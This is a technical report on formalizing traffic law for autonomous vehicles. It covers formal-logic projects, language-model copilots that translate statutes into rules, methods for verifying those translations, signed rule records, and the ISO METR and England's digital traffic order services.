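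Neither version helps a vehicle that has no lawful option, like the truck outside the closed yard. One proposal for such cases is a "rulebook", which Manas and colleagues describe as a ranking of rules by importance. A truck that follows a rulebook still breaks a rule, but picks the least important one. A work vehicle on ramp R, by contrast, breaks no rule because the permission overrides the ban.

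### The main projects since 2015

Liability was an early motive for this work. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Rizaldi and Althoff argued that if a car provably always obeys the traffic rules, it cannot be held responsible for a collision. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to formalize some of the highway rules in the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national traffic codes. Their argument would require a complete set of rules, though.

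Two years later Rizaldi and colleagues formalized three rules from the German paragraph on overtaking: a driver moving out must not endanger traffic behind, must return to the right lane as soon as possible, and must not obstruct the vehicle being overtaken. They also proved that their program for checking safe distances was correct, given its assumptions about braking and reaction times. Such a check must consider the cars' positions throughout braking as well as where they would stop, because a fast car with strong brakes can hit a slower car with weak brakes while both are still moving.

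Rizaldi and colleagues tested their rules on one simulated overtaking manoeuvre. The car passed every rule except the one requiring it to return to its lane "as soon as possible". They had read this to mean that the car starts to move back exactly when it is safe, and the car had waited a little. When they changed "exactly when" to "only when", the car passed. But a car that never left the fast lane would also pass the weaker rule, so the change removed the duty to return promptly. A time limit would probably be closer to the law, and they suggest a logic that allows one.

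#### German motorways

By 2020 researchers were testing larger sets of rules on real traffic. Maierhofer and colleagues presented nine rules in metric temporal logic, drawing on the German regulation, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They tested eight of them on more than 2,500 vehicles, mainly from drone recordings of German highways:

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
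|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 63% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 95% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 78% |
| Do not impede traffic by driving slowly | 99.8% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Leave a lane for emergency vehicles in congestion | 100% |
| All eight rules | 37% |

The perfect scores don't mean much, because nobody in the recordings stopped or turned around, and the situation that calls for an emergency lane never arose. The safe-distance result is more striking, because more than a third failed even though the formula assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which might suit a computer but is very generous to human drivers. Each recording lasted only several seconds, so a longer one would presumably have caught more violations.

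Esterle and colleagues formalized six rules for dual carriageways in the same year, using temporal logic without time limits. They described passing on the right as a sequence in which a car stays behind another until it is to the other car's right, then stays to the right until it is in front. Rizaldi and colleagues, working from the same paragraph of the law, had defined overtaking as changing lanes, passing and returning, but Esterle and colleagues followed a German court, which had held that passing alone is enough.

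German law requires a vehicle to overtake at a "substantially higher speed". A court ruling set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and the team applied it to cars because they had no other figure.

They tested their rules on recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. The zipper-merge rule requires cars from two lanes to take turns where one lane ends. About 1% of vehicles broke it in the German recording and just over 2% in the Chinese one. Roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. Drivers were too close to the car in front about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. The Chinese figures measure how often drivers in China broke German rules, which did not apply to them.

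The 8% isn't directly comparable to the 37% of vehicles that failed Maierhofer and colleagues' distance rule. The 8% is a share of time, while the 37% includes any vehicle that followed too closely, even for two seconds. The traffic and the reaction times also differed.

Formalizing the rules also exposed a contradiction in the German regulation. It gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way, but the zipper-merge rule requires drivers to let others in. Esterle and colleagues found that the regulation does not make the zipper merge an exception to the right of way, and they left the right-of-way rule out of their formulas.

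#### Overtaking in Queensland

Bhuiyan and colleagues moved from temporal logic to defeasible deontic logic because Queensland's overtaking rules contain many exceptions. One rule forbids drivers from passing on the right of certain long vehicles that are turning right, "unless it is safe to do so".

Thirty-two licensed drivers, eight of them driving instructors, watched videos of 40 simulated manoeuvres and judged whether each was legal. Their judgments matched the system's verdicts 84% of the time in clear cases and 59% of the time in borderline cases, which is not far above chance.

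The borderline result counts less against the system than the clear cases do, because the researchers deliberately placed the borderline manoeuvres close to the system's own thresholds. If the system required 10 metres, for example, a borderline case might have 9 or 11. People disagreed with the system about one time in six even when the manoeuvre was far from any threshold, and we can't tell from the experiment who was right. Driving instructors know the rules well, but traffic lawyers would have been better judges of legal accuracy. The system also did not run in real time.

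#### Britain's Highway Code in Logical English

More recent work has tried to make the formal rules readable. In *Mind the Gaps* (2025), Sartor, Wyner and Contissa used Logical English for the junction rules in Britain's Highway Code (rules 170 to 183). Logical English is a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into Prolog, so a lawyer can read the same rules that a car can run.

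Their simulation separates detecting a violation from judging it. When a vehicle enters a junction on red, a roadside monitor records a "potential violation". A second program, the validator, then checks whether the vehicle had a lawful reason. It gives an ordinary car a "punishable violation" but excuses an ambulance. The researchers assumed that all sensor readings were correct.

Sartor and Wyner (2025) published some of the code that December in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*. The code keeps the Highway Code's distinction between "must", which marks a legal requirement, and "should", which marks advice that courts may still take into account. Because the code is readable, its gaps are easy to find. Rule 170 tells a driver to give way to pedestrians crossing a road that the driver is turning into or out of. The Logical English version applies this duty to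 any vehicle at a junction, including one going straight on. Rule 171 tells drivers to stop at a stop sign and then wait for a safe gap, but the printed version contains only the duty to stop.

The exceptions are too broad as well. One excuses any vehicle of the type "emergency vehicle", which would include an ambulance driving back to its garage. Another excuses any vehicle that has a "justification", and being in a hurry could count as one. A lawyer with no programming experience could find all these problems in a few minutes, which is a good argument for Logical English, because the same mistakes would be much harder to see in the Prolog. Sartor and Wyner present the code as a proof of concept and have not yet published performance figures.

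### How much of the law the formulas cover

No one seems to have formalized a complete traffic code. Manas and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2025 and found that most research covered only some rules, such as those for highways or basic traffic signals. They called encoding and maintaining even one jurisdiction's full code "daunting". They gave no percentage of rules covered, which would be hard to calculate because a single paragraph can produce several formal rules. The projects above covered only small sets, such as three overtaking rules, nine motorway rules or the junction rules of the Highway Code.

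Formalizing each rule takes a lot of work. The overtaking example with the long vehicle required five Queensland rules, which Bhuiyan and colleagues broke down into 38 basic statements. They wrote by hand the database queries that decide whether each statement is true. They also cite earlier research in which people formalized the same legal text very differently, although a shared method and naming convention greatly improved agreement.

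That work recurs whenever the law changes. A new exception may need only one line, but someone still has to check how it interacts with every other rule. Computers can search for conflicts, but Manas and colleagues warn that the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to check them all. Automated translation could reduce the writing, but the rules would still need review.

A formula may also not mean the same as the law it is supposed to express. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* calls this problem "significant and unresolved" and proposes a combination of automated checks. Such checks can compare a formula with another formula or with a list of properties it should have, but a person still has to compare it with the statute. Rizaldi and colleagues' proof has the same limit. It guarantees that the program computes safe distances correctly,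 but not that a judge would call those distances safe.

Ordinary software has most of these problems too, and they are harder to see there. A programmer who codes the ramp R closure directly also has to decide what happens at midnight and to the car that entered at 21:59, and may do so without noticing. A formula makes these decisions explicit, so a lawyer or road official can question them. Developers can also test it on thousands of recorded vehicles, and a checker can report exactly which condition led to a refusal.

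Formal logic is best suited to rules that are short, measurable and used often, such as closure orders. Most closure orders differ only in the road, the hours and the exempt vehicles, so experts could carefully check one formula with blanks for those details. California's "direct route" clause for trucks is much less suitable, because the state has not fully settled what "direct" means.

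## How compliance copilots translate legal text

Language models can now do much of the writing that researchers in Germany and Queensland did by hand. A compliance copilot starts from the legal text and ends with a draft rule for a person to approve. Most published systems cover only part of this work, which has six steps:

| Step | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Statutes, permits and orders | A dated set of current texts | An amendment or attached map is missing |
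| Retrieve | A question or a driving scene | The provisions that apply | The search misses the passage with the exception |
| Extract | The retrieved provisions | Who must do what, when and where, and the exceptions | "Or" turns into "and" |
| Draft | The extracted parts | A formal rule | A temporary condition turns into a permanent ban |
| Test | The formal rule and sample situations | Verdicts and a list of faults | The tests repeat the rule's own mistake |
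| Review | The rule, its source and the test results | An approved, corrected or rejected rule | The reviewer checks the form and misses the meaning |

Errors carry over from one step to the next. If a copilot found the right provisions for 90% of rules and translated 80% of those correctly, only 72% of its drafts would be right.

### Collecting and retrieving the text

The assistant for unmanned aircraft that Immordino and colleagues presented in March 2026 still relies on people for much of the first step. The researchers divided European guidance on assessing the risks of drone flights into passages by hand, one for each article or item of guidance, because automatic splitting can cut a requirement in half. A language model rewrote the tables as prose. The researchers left out the figures, which rarely contain requirements in that material. Omitting figures would be riskier with closure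 orders, because an order may show the closed stretch of road only on a map, and the copilot would then lack the location of the closure.

To answer a question, the assistant searches for passages with a similar meaning and passages that share words with the question. It merges the two rankings and gives up to ten passages to a language model, which must answer using only those passages and cite them. If the passages don't support an answer, the model must state what is missing. It may not issue an approval or use wording that a reader could mistake for one.

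The retrieval test was very small: the researchers describe 15 questions about five passages, but their percentages are consistent with 12 questions about four. When a question used the document's own terms, the search always ranked the right passage first. When the researchers thoroughly reworked the question, the right passage was missing from the top ten results a quarter of the time.

Even with perfect retrieval, the retrieved text and citations fully supported only half of the answers. When retrieval was weak, the assistant tended to give plausible answers that left out conditions, exceptions or thresholds. Such omissions are hard to notice because the answer looks complete.

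In a second test, the assistant classified five drone operations, answering each question ten times and keeping the majority answer. It was right 81.8% of the time overall but only 66.6% on the regulatory pathway (the authorization route an operation should follow). Its pathway answers were 83.3% consistent from run to run, so a repeated answer is weak evidence of a correct one.

Retrieval also limits compliance tools outside transport. In *CTRAG*, Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026) describe a system that checks company documents against questions drawn from regulations. They tuned the passage size and the number of passages retrieved for each question. The final version found 85% of the cases it should have found, a measure known as recall.

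### Matching laws to driving scenes

A vehicle encounters scenes rather than written questions, so its copilot has to determine which provisions apply to each scene. Keyword search does this poorly. In a work zone, for example, Jian and colleagues note that a search may return general speed limits and miss the special duties that apply there.

Their system, published in April 2026, uses a catalogue of 227 scene features, including types of intersection, road markings, weather and temporary traffic control. The researchers divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each with the features it requires. To reproduce these labels, a language model answers one yes-or-no question for each pair of provision and feature. The researchers left the model unchanged and instead trained a short add-on to the question for each feature, which works rather like a learned definition.

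The system retrieves a provision when the scene has every feature on the provision's list. If a copilot labelled the ramp R order "ramp", "night" and "closure sign", the system would retrieve it in any scene with all three. If the copilot wrongly added "roadworks", the system would miss the order at a signposted ramp where no work was visible. If it left out a label instead, the system would retrieve the order too often.

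Jian and colleagues compared their method with several others, including these three:

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| Trained feature definitions | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

Precision is the share of assigned labels that were correct, and F1 combines precision with recall. The language model alone found nearly all the right labels but added many wrong ones. It often assigned "intersection" to provisions that mentioned only traffic lights, presumably because the two usually occur together. After fine-tuning, the model assigned so few labels that it missed most of the right ones. With the new method, about a quarter of the assigned labels were still wrong.

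Every method ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The trained definitions helped it a great deal, but a much larger model might not need them.

#### From provisions to driving requirements

The second half of the system sorts the retrieved provisions into requirements and prohibitions for the vehicle. The researchers tested it on 5,897 Chinese traffic scenarios, divided into 104,608 shorter units. Most units repeated the same features, so the test effectively covered 896 distinct combinations.

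For mandatory behaviour, the system scored 0.733, against 0.364 for the best baseline, ordinary retrieval. For prohibited behaviour, it scored 0.772, against 0.390 for a retrieval method that links related passages in a graph. Both scores are roughly double the baseline scores. Jian and colleagues describe the gains of 36.9% and 38.2% as relative, but they are differences in percentage points, as is the 29.1% gain they report for matching laws to scenes.

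These scores measure how many words a derived requirement shares with a reference answer. "Do not overtake on the right" and "Do overtake on the right" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings, so a score of 0.733 doesn't mean that 73% of the requirements were legally correct.

The competition where the system monitored 20 automated vehicles provides somewhat better evidence. Experts checked the system's findings and confirmed them all. That suggests few false alarms, though it is weaker evidence about violations the system may have missed.

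### Extracting duties and drafting the rule

*TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024), an early system for this step, used language models to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. The researchers collected 50 rules and gave each model two worked examples. GPT-4 translated 43.75% of the rules correctly when the examples showed only the rule and its formula, and 72.91% when the prompt also showed the reasoning in between. Those percentages match 21 and 35 correct translations out of 48 rules, presumably the 50 minus the two examples.

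The models are long out of date, but their mistakes are still instructive. The most common was choosing the wrong logical connective. For example, one rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", and the "and" has to be translated as "or" in logic. A vehicle is never at both at once, so a formula with "and" would never apply.

The researchers also settled some hard questions before giving the model the text. German law requires drivers to keep to a speed at which they can control the vehicle. The researchers give the example of replacing this vague phrase with a concrete one, a speed below the maximum limit. But a car in thick fog can be under the limit and still be going too fast to control, so even a perfect translation of the simplified rule would misstate the law.

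#### The four-stage translation into Prolog

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, from September 2026, leaves more of the interpretation to the model. Its prompt guides the model through four stages. For a rule against overtaking in the oncoming lane on a road with a solid white line, they work like this:

1. The model extracts the parts of the rule. The driver is the one bound, overtaking is the action, using the oncoming lane is the method, and the white line is the condition. The rule is a prohibition with no stated exception. The model also lists unstated facts, such as that the road has at least two lanes.
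2. It describes the scene in ordinary language, with a driver behind a slower vehicle who would have to cross the line to pass.
3. It writes the rule in Prolog, using a list of 60 existing terms where they fit. The method stays separate from the action, because the rule still allows a driver to overtake without entering the oncoming lane.
4. It puts the original rule, the extracted parts, the scene, the code and a short explanation into one fixed format, so that a reviewer can trace each part of the code.

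The researchers tested the four-stage method with GPT-4.1 on 20 rules from German court decisions about solid white lines. People judged 15 of the translations correct. Two simpler methods used 19 worked examples instead of the four stages. The one that started from the ordinary text got 12 right, and the one that started from a loose form of Logical English got 11.

The two methods had different outcomes on five rules. The four-stage method succeeded on four of them and the ordinary-text method on one. With so few rules, the four-stage method's lead in the totals could easily be due to chance.

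Every method failed to translate three rules. The first forbids a driver to start overtaking when the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, and no translation captured the link between the narrow lane and the ban. Under the second, crossing the line does not breach a separate ban on overtaking. The third allows a pedestrian to trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane. The last two neither require nor forbid any action by drivers, which may be why they fitted poorly into a scheme of duties and prohibitions.

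The model also had trouble translating time conditions. Prolog has no built-in symbols for "until" or "while", so an instruction to stop until the light turns green tended to become a plain prohibition. A car that followed it literally would never leave the light. The "while" in the ramp R order could lead to the same mistake. The model handled many "unless" clauses correctly, but it didn't consistently record which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

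When the legal text used vague terms, the model often produced a condition called "safe distance" without a number. A person would have to supply the number before the rule could run.

Models stronger than GPT-4.1 were available by late 2026, so a copilot built now would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it still couldn't extract a number that the law doesn't specify.

### Turning a regulation into a program

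A copilot can also turn the regulation into ordinary program code. In *Code-as-Auditor*, from September 2026, GPT-5 writes three-part code for each provision. The first part tests whether the provision applies, and the second tests whether the case complies. The third records any effect on other provisions, such as an exception that removes a duty in one of them. For ramp R, the first part would test the hour, the signs and the type of vehicle, and the second would test whether the vehicle is on the ramp.

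A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, then supplies the program with facts by answering questions about who acted, what they did, when and where. Each answer is true, false, or "none" if the case file has no evidence either way.

One Korean case shows why the separate questions help. An agency passed facial images to outside companies in June 2020 but did not disclose this until October 2021. A language model working without the code judged the arrangement compliant because the agency had disclosed it. The question about timing revealed the 16-month delay.

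The researchers tested the system mainly on privacy law and the EU's AI Act, not on traffic law. Its F1 score was 90.7 on the AI Act, 61.2 on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and 55.3 on Korea's privacy law, compared with 87.6, 57.8 and 43.0 for the best competing methods. The Korean law has the most cross-references per article of the three, so the system may also score low on traffic codes, where exceptions often refer to other rules.

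The system uses one prompt to generate code and another to score it on five criteria, including valid syntax and logical completeness, and repeats this loop for up to ten rounds. When the researchers removed the loop, the code contained syntax errors and every score fell to zero. But after 14 rounds, the score on the Korean law had fallen by 16.3 points.

A robot also needs to treat missing evidence differently. If the file doesn't prove a breach, the system finds no violation, which makes sense for a regulator who carries the burden of proof. In a robotaxi, the same default would treat ramp R as open whenever the car failed to detect the signs, as the defeasible rules did.

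### A wrong rule with perfect syntax

A syntax check tests whether a rule follows the grammar of its formal language. The brackets must match, and each term must exist and have the right number of inputs. The check does not compare the rule with the law. Any language that can express the correct rule can also express many wrong but grammatical ones.

In the 2024 test by Manas and colleagues, every formula from GPT-4's better run was grammatical, but more than a quarter were wrong. The self-checking loop in *Code-as-Auditor* has the same limit, as its developers acknowledge. It confirms that the code is a well-formed procedure, but not that the code preserves the statute's meaning.

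Suppose a copilot translates the ramp R order like this:

> G ( night ∧ ¬work → ¬on_R )

This formula is correct except that it lacks the sign condition, because the copilot dropped the words "while closure signs are on display". The mistake is plausible because the hours from 22:00 to 05:00 already seem to fully specify when the ramp is closed.

The best way to find a missing condition is to start with a case that the order forbids and change one fact at a time:

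| Vehicle on ramp R | Under the order | Under the faulty formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car, 23:00, signs up | Forbidden | Violation |
| Ordinary car, 14:00, signs up | Allowed | No violation |
| Work vehicle, 23:00, signs up | Allowed | No violation |
| Ordinary car, 23:00, no signs | Allowed | **Violation** |

The faulty formula passes the first three tests and fails only the last, which a tester who thought of the order as a night-time closure might never try.

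This mistake could go unnoticed for a long time because it makes the robotaxi too cautious. The car would take another exit on nights when the ramp was open, and nobody would report a violation. Omitting a condition from a permission would be more dangerous. If the order exempted work vehicles only while their amber lights were flashing, dropping that condition would also let them in with their lights off.

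The expected answers in such a table have to come from the order. If the copilot works them out from its own formula, it will list "forbidden" in the last row and the faulty rule will pass.

Comments in generated code are not reliable evidence that the code applies the law correctly. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a small test in which GPT-4 translated four legal statements into code. Three of the translations ran and looked right but expressed the wrong rule. Two of these three placed a duty on the wrong people, and in one of those two, the model's comments gave the correct outcome. A reviewer who read the comments without running the code could easily have approved it.

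### What each check can find

Five kinds of check are available, and they differ in whether they would catch the missing sign condition:

| Check | What it compares | Would it find the missing condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | The rule with a list of required fields and allowed terms | Only if the list requires an entry for signs |
| Solver check | The formula with another formula, or with itself | Only if the other formula includes the signs |
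| Example cases | The rule's verdicts with answers taken from the law | Yes, if one case has no signs |
| Back-translation | The original text with an English version of the formula | Yes, if a person compares the two |
| Legal review | The rule with the law | Probably, if the reviewer can read the rule |

Schema validation takes little compute and is worth running on every draft, but it mainly tests form. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) describes 22 automated tests for code generated from legal text. One tests whether the code runs, five test its structure, and 16 test its meaning by comparing its contents with a prepared answer key. A copilot translating a new closure order wouldn't have an answer key, so it couldn't run those 16 tests.

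A solver searches for values that make a formula true. It would immediately find the midnight error in the ramp R closure, because no values satisfy that formula. It can also find a situation where two formulas give different results. Given the correct and faulty versions of the ramp R rule, it would return a night with no signs. But this comparison requires a correct version, and someone who already had one would have little need for the copilot.

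#### Translating the rule back

Back-translation is meant to check a translation when there is no answer key. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a language model translate each legal rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver compared the two formulas. If they differed, the model looked for the faulty step and repaired it, for up to three rounds.

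They tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code. With Claude Opus 4.6, the two formulas agreed for 44.7% of the rules before repair and 85.3% afterwards. With GPT-5.2, agreement rose from 61.3% to 82.7%. Agreement reached 90.7% when Claude located the faults and GPT-5.2 did everything else.

These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. In 55% of its diagnoses on the traffic rules, Claude identified the last translation, from English back into logic, as the faulty step. Repairing that step doesn't change the first formula, which is the one a robot would use. Some of the rise to 85.3% therefore came from fixing the check rather than the rule.

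One of the researchers also judged 25 formulas from the traffic code and the state's wildlife code by hand, without seeing the solver's verdicts. The formula was faithful to the law in 13 of the 14 cases that had passed and 8 of the 11 that had failed. A pass is therefore mildly reassuring, and a failure mostly shows that the rule needs a closer look. In an automatic comparison of the English texts, a higher share of passing rules, about 16%, had drifted in meaning, but the researchers consider that comparison unreliable on legal language.

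The faulty ramp R rule would probably pass. Translated back into English, it would become something like "Only work vehicles may be on ramp R between 22:00 and 05:00." Translating that sentence again would give the same faulty formula, and the solver would report a match. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect when the first and last translations omit the same condition. A road official who read the English sentence next to the order would probably notice within seconds that it left out the signs.

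Every attempt at repair failed for some kinds of rules, including exceptions, nested combinations of "and" and "or", and limits that depend on another value. In some cases the English version restated an exception as a positive rule, and the next translation reversed its meaning. Permits and closure orders contain many exceptions, so their translations may be worse than the average for the Texas rules.

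The method also handles each rule separately, so it would be poorly suited to rules that rely on definitions elsewhere in the regulations. California's restriction on trucks using 25 mph roads, for example, depends on how the regulations define "direct route" and "local roads".

### What the human reviewer needs

Amrollahi and colleagues warn against using their output, even when it has passed their check, in autonomous systems or other safety-critical applications without review by an independent expert in formal methods. That expert can tell whether the formula is logically sound, but may not know whether a court would read the law that way. In their 2025 survey, Manas and colleagues recommend that legal experts validate the rules, including any numbers engineers have added.

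But lawyers may struggle to read the formal version. Wiles reproduces a formula for a single sentence ordering people to leave a room if they are blond or not wearing a tie. The formula fills several lines of symbols, and Wiles doubts that any lawyer would write one like it. A copilot should therefore give the reviewer the formula, an English version of the rule, and a table of example cases.

The copilot should also list the choices it made where the law didn't specify what to do, such as the 60-second limit for clearing ramp R. Otherwise the reviewer may approve that limit without realising that it isn't in the order.

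The copilot could also help reviewers catch omissions with a simple display that links each phrase of the order to the part of the formula that represents it and highlights any phrase without a match. In the faulty translation of the ramp R order, it would highlight "while closure signs are on display". The copilot might instead link that phrase to the wrong part of the formula, so the reviewer would still have to check the links, but this is much easier than searching the formula for a missing condition.

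## The rule record and how it reaches the robot

To stay off ramp R, a fleet needs a rule record as well as the approved formula. The record adds where the ramp starts, who closed it and when the order ends. It also lets a car check whether a newer version of the formula exists.

### A record for ramp R

Suppose a state highway agency issued the ramp R closure as Order 417 and then made a record of it. The details are as invented as the ramp:

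| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing authority | State highway agency, District 4 | The order's heading |
| Source clause | Order 417, clause 1, with its exact wording | The order |
| Requirement | Stay off the ramp; 60 seconds to clear it at 22:00 | The order, plus an engineer's time limit |
| Area | Ramp R as a road segment on map version 88 | A map that someone at the agency marked up |
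| Times | Every day, 22:00 to 05:00 the next day, local time | The order, with "every day" and "the next day" added |
| Who is bound | All vehicles | The order |
| Exceptions | Work vehicles; the exception overrides the ban | The order |
| Conditions and evidence | Signs on display: the road crew's report or a camera image. Work vehicle: the contractor's list of number plates | Conditions from the order, evidence chosen by the agency |
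| Version | 2, replacing version 1 | The agency's files |
| Expiry | 30 April, 05:00 | The roadworks contract |
| Check again by | 15 minutes after download | The agency's choice |
| Digital signature | The agency's, covering every field above | The agency's signing software |

The order is a single sentence, so someone had to look up or decide much of this. For example, the order has no end date, so the agency had to take one from the roadworks contract.

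The issuing authority and the source clause let a reviewer trace the record back to the law. They also help settle whether the rule is valid, which can be uncertain for a Texan city's ordinance on driverless trucks. Finally, they limit who may change the record later, so that a neighbouring district cannot reopen ramp R.

If another road crosses above the closed ramp on a bridge, a flat outline on a map contains both roads, so a car on the bridge will appear to be on the ramp. Tying the rule to a road segment avoids this problem, but segment numbers can change when the mapmaker issues a new edition, so the record must also include the map version.

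The words "local time" also matter. If ramp R were in California and an engineer stored its hours in Universal Time during the winter, 22:00 would be stored as 06:00. After the clocks go forward in March, 06:00 Universal Time is 23:00 in California, so the record would wrongly show the ramp as open between 22:00 and 23:00 every night until the clocks went back.

The "who is bound" field is simple here because the order covers all vehicles. In a record of the robotaxi company's fog condition, it would name the permit holder.

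Each condition needs its own evidence. A clock is enough for the hours, but not for the signs or the exception for work vehicles.

#### Expiry, freshness and signatures

The expiry date is when the rule ends, while the "check again by" time is when the car's copy becomes too old to rely on, even if the rule has weeks left to run. A car that downloaded the record this morning and then lost its connection has a stale copy of an unexpired rule, and the agency may have changed the hours since the download.

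To sign a record, the agency's software combines the record's contents with a secret key to produce a short code. The car's software checks that code with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered even one character of the record.

A valid signature therefore proves that the agency signed this exact text, but not that the agency translated the order correctly or that the record is current. Version 1 still has a valid signature after version 2 replaces it, so an attacker or a slow server could deliver the old version and the car would accept it. For this reason, the signature should cover the version, the expiry date and the re-check time, and the car needs some way to learn the latest version number.

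### Missing and stale fields

A blank field is ambiguous. An empty expiry date could mean that the rule is permanent or that a clerk forgot to enter the date. A good format has separate entries for "no limit" and "not known" so that software can distinguish the two cases.

Suppose, though, that the software treats every blank as "no limit". The following faults would then change the answer for ramp R, with the closure signs up throughout:

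| Fault in the car's copy | Vehicle and time | Correct answer | Answer from the faulty copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours missing | Ordinary car, 14:00 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Exception missing | Work vehicle, 23:00 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Map segment missing, outline only | Car on the bridge above, 23:00 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Stale hours: version 3 starts at 21:00 | Ordinary car, 21:30 | Forbidden | **Allowed** |
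| Stale expiry: the works overran by two weeks | Ordinary car, 23:00 on 1 May | Forbidden | **Allowed** |

The missing fields make the robotaxi avoid driving that the rule allows, as the dropped sign condition did. If the rule were a permission, missing fields would make the robotaxi do things the rule doesn't allow. The stale fields let it break the rule, but if the agency shortens the closure, stale fields only cause an unnecessary detour.

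Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must not let an automated vehicle that a private customer owns or leases drive itself on public roads until the vehicle has installed the available legal and mapping updates that the manufacturer has validated and released. This rule deals with customers who ignore updates. The manufacturer still needs a reliable way to receive new rules, because it can't release an update for a change it doesn't know about.

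### The ISO 24315 series

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing standards for publishing and delivering records like this one, under the name "management of electronic traffic regulations" (METR).

Satnavs have displayed speed limits for years, but ISO/TC 204, the ISO committee responsible for METR, notes that these are only informative. If the displayed limit is wrong, the driver must still obey the posted one. An automated driving system needs more trustworthy information, so METR focuses on the whole chain from the authority to the vehicle.

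A draft from ISO divides this chain into a regulation system, a distribution system, a consumer system and a discrepancy-handling system. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), the part of the series that sets out the overall architecture, describes the flow of information through them. For ramp R it would go roughly like this:

1. The highway agency enacts Order 417. On the regulation side, a translator turns it into an electronic rule, which then goes through verification and approval, and the signing organisation adds its signature.
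2. The distribution system collects the rules for an area and sends them to the users who need them, such as robotaxis heading for the freeway.
3. The consumer system in the car verifies the signature and combines the rule with supporting data, such as the time, the car's location and what its cameras detect.
4. If the posted sign gives 21:00 and the record gives 22:00, the car sends a discrepancy report. The discrepancy-handling system passes it to someone who can investigate and correct whichever is wrong.

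In another information flow, the centre that manages road maintenance reports the status of traffic control devices, including whether a crew has put them in place. This is especially useful for ramp R, because a robotaxi choosing its exit a mile away could learn that the closure signs were up before its cameras could detect them. The report could be wrong, though, if the signs had changed since the crew's last visit.

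ISO separates pre-announced rules from emergent ones. A closure planned for next month is pre-announced, and a car can download it well before the trip. If a crash closes ramp R tonight, the closure is emergent. The car won't request new records yet because its existing ones still count as fresh, so the distribution system has to push the closure to it. If the push fails and the car re-checks every 15 minutes, it could keep treating the ramp as open for up to 15 minutes.

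Discrepancy reports can also be wrong. METR provides for contacting a manufacturer if its cars keep reporting errors that don't exist, perhaps because their cameras misread a certain sign. Otherwise the agency's staff could spend much of their time investigating correct records.

The series covers rules for mobile robots in public areas as well as for cars, and it treats the operators of campuses and other private grounds as rule makers. The same system could in principle deliver both a hospital campus's rules and a motorway speed limit.

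#### The status of each part

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vocabulary | Published in 2025 |
| 2 | How the system should work in practice | Published in October 2025 |
| 3 | Overall requirements and architecture | Published in October 2025 |
| 4 | Requirements for each of the four systems | Draft, in the approval phase in June 2026 |

Part 2 is a technical report that describes the operational concept, and Part 3 contains formal requirements. The work has taken longer than its organisers hoped. ISO/TC 204's *Management of Electronic Surface Transport Regulations (METR) Vision* (2021) suggested the set might be complete by the end of 2024.

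Once the standards are published, someone still has to put the rule records on a server. The standards leave the content of the rules to the authorities, and each country decides what legal effect an electronic rule has. According to ISO, many places start by treating electronic rules as supplementary information rather than as regulation. Regions can keep using existing data formats, such as Europe's DATEX II and America's Work Zone Data Exchange, though ISO would prefer these formats to be upgraded to meet its full requirements for trustworthiness.

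### Public rule feeds

#### England's digital traffic orders

British councils set speed limits, parking restrictions and one-way streets through traffic regulation orders, which are usually paper documents. A digital traffic regulation order (D-TRO) is a machine-readable version. The Department for Transport's *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* describes it as a digital extract of the order rather than a legal document. Software can fetch these extracts from a central repository. Traffic authorities or their software suppliers add the extracts to the repository, according to HAUC(UK)'s *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025).

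*TROs to go digital* (Huseyin, 2025) reported that the service had entered public beta, a trial open to everyone, by early October 2025. TransportXtra's *Transforming TROs* (2025) reported that over 30 organisations took part in the earlier private trial. That is the closest available figure for coverage, but it is a poor measure. England has roughly 150 local highway authorities, so even if every participant had been one of them, they would have made up only about a fifth. Taking part also doesn't mean that a council has digitised all its orders.

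Publication is still voluntary. The Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* says that traffic authorities in England will have to publish their orders in the standard format once the necessary legislation is in force. *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, a page from AppyWay, which sells software to councils, says they will then have about 12 weeks to start producing new orders in that format. It also reports that in September 2026 the government confirmed £37,000 for each English highway authority, or about £5.5 million in total.

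The requirement AppyWay describes applies to new orders. A weight limit from 1987 could therefore still exist only on paper long after the deadline, so a truck's software couldn't safely treat a street with no D-TRO as unrestricted.

#### European road data

European countries share traffic data through national access points, which are websites or databases where others can find it. Soni, Reshad and Kotilainen (2025), in *Digital twin use cases*, a report for Europe's road directors, asked road operators and other stakeholders which rules they most wanted to digitise. Speed limits, road markings, changing regulations and direction rules such as no-entry came first. Roadworks and closures were in the second group, height and weight limits came fourth, and restrictions on dangerous goods came fifth and last.

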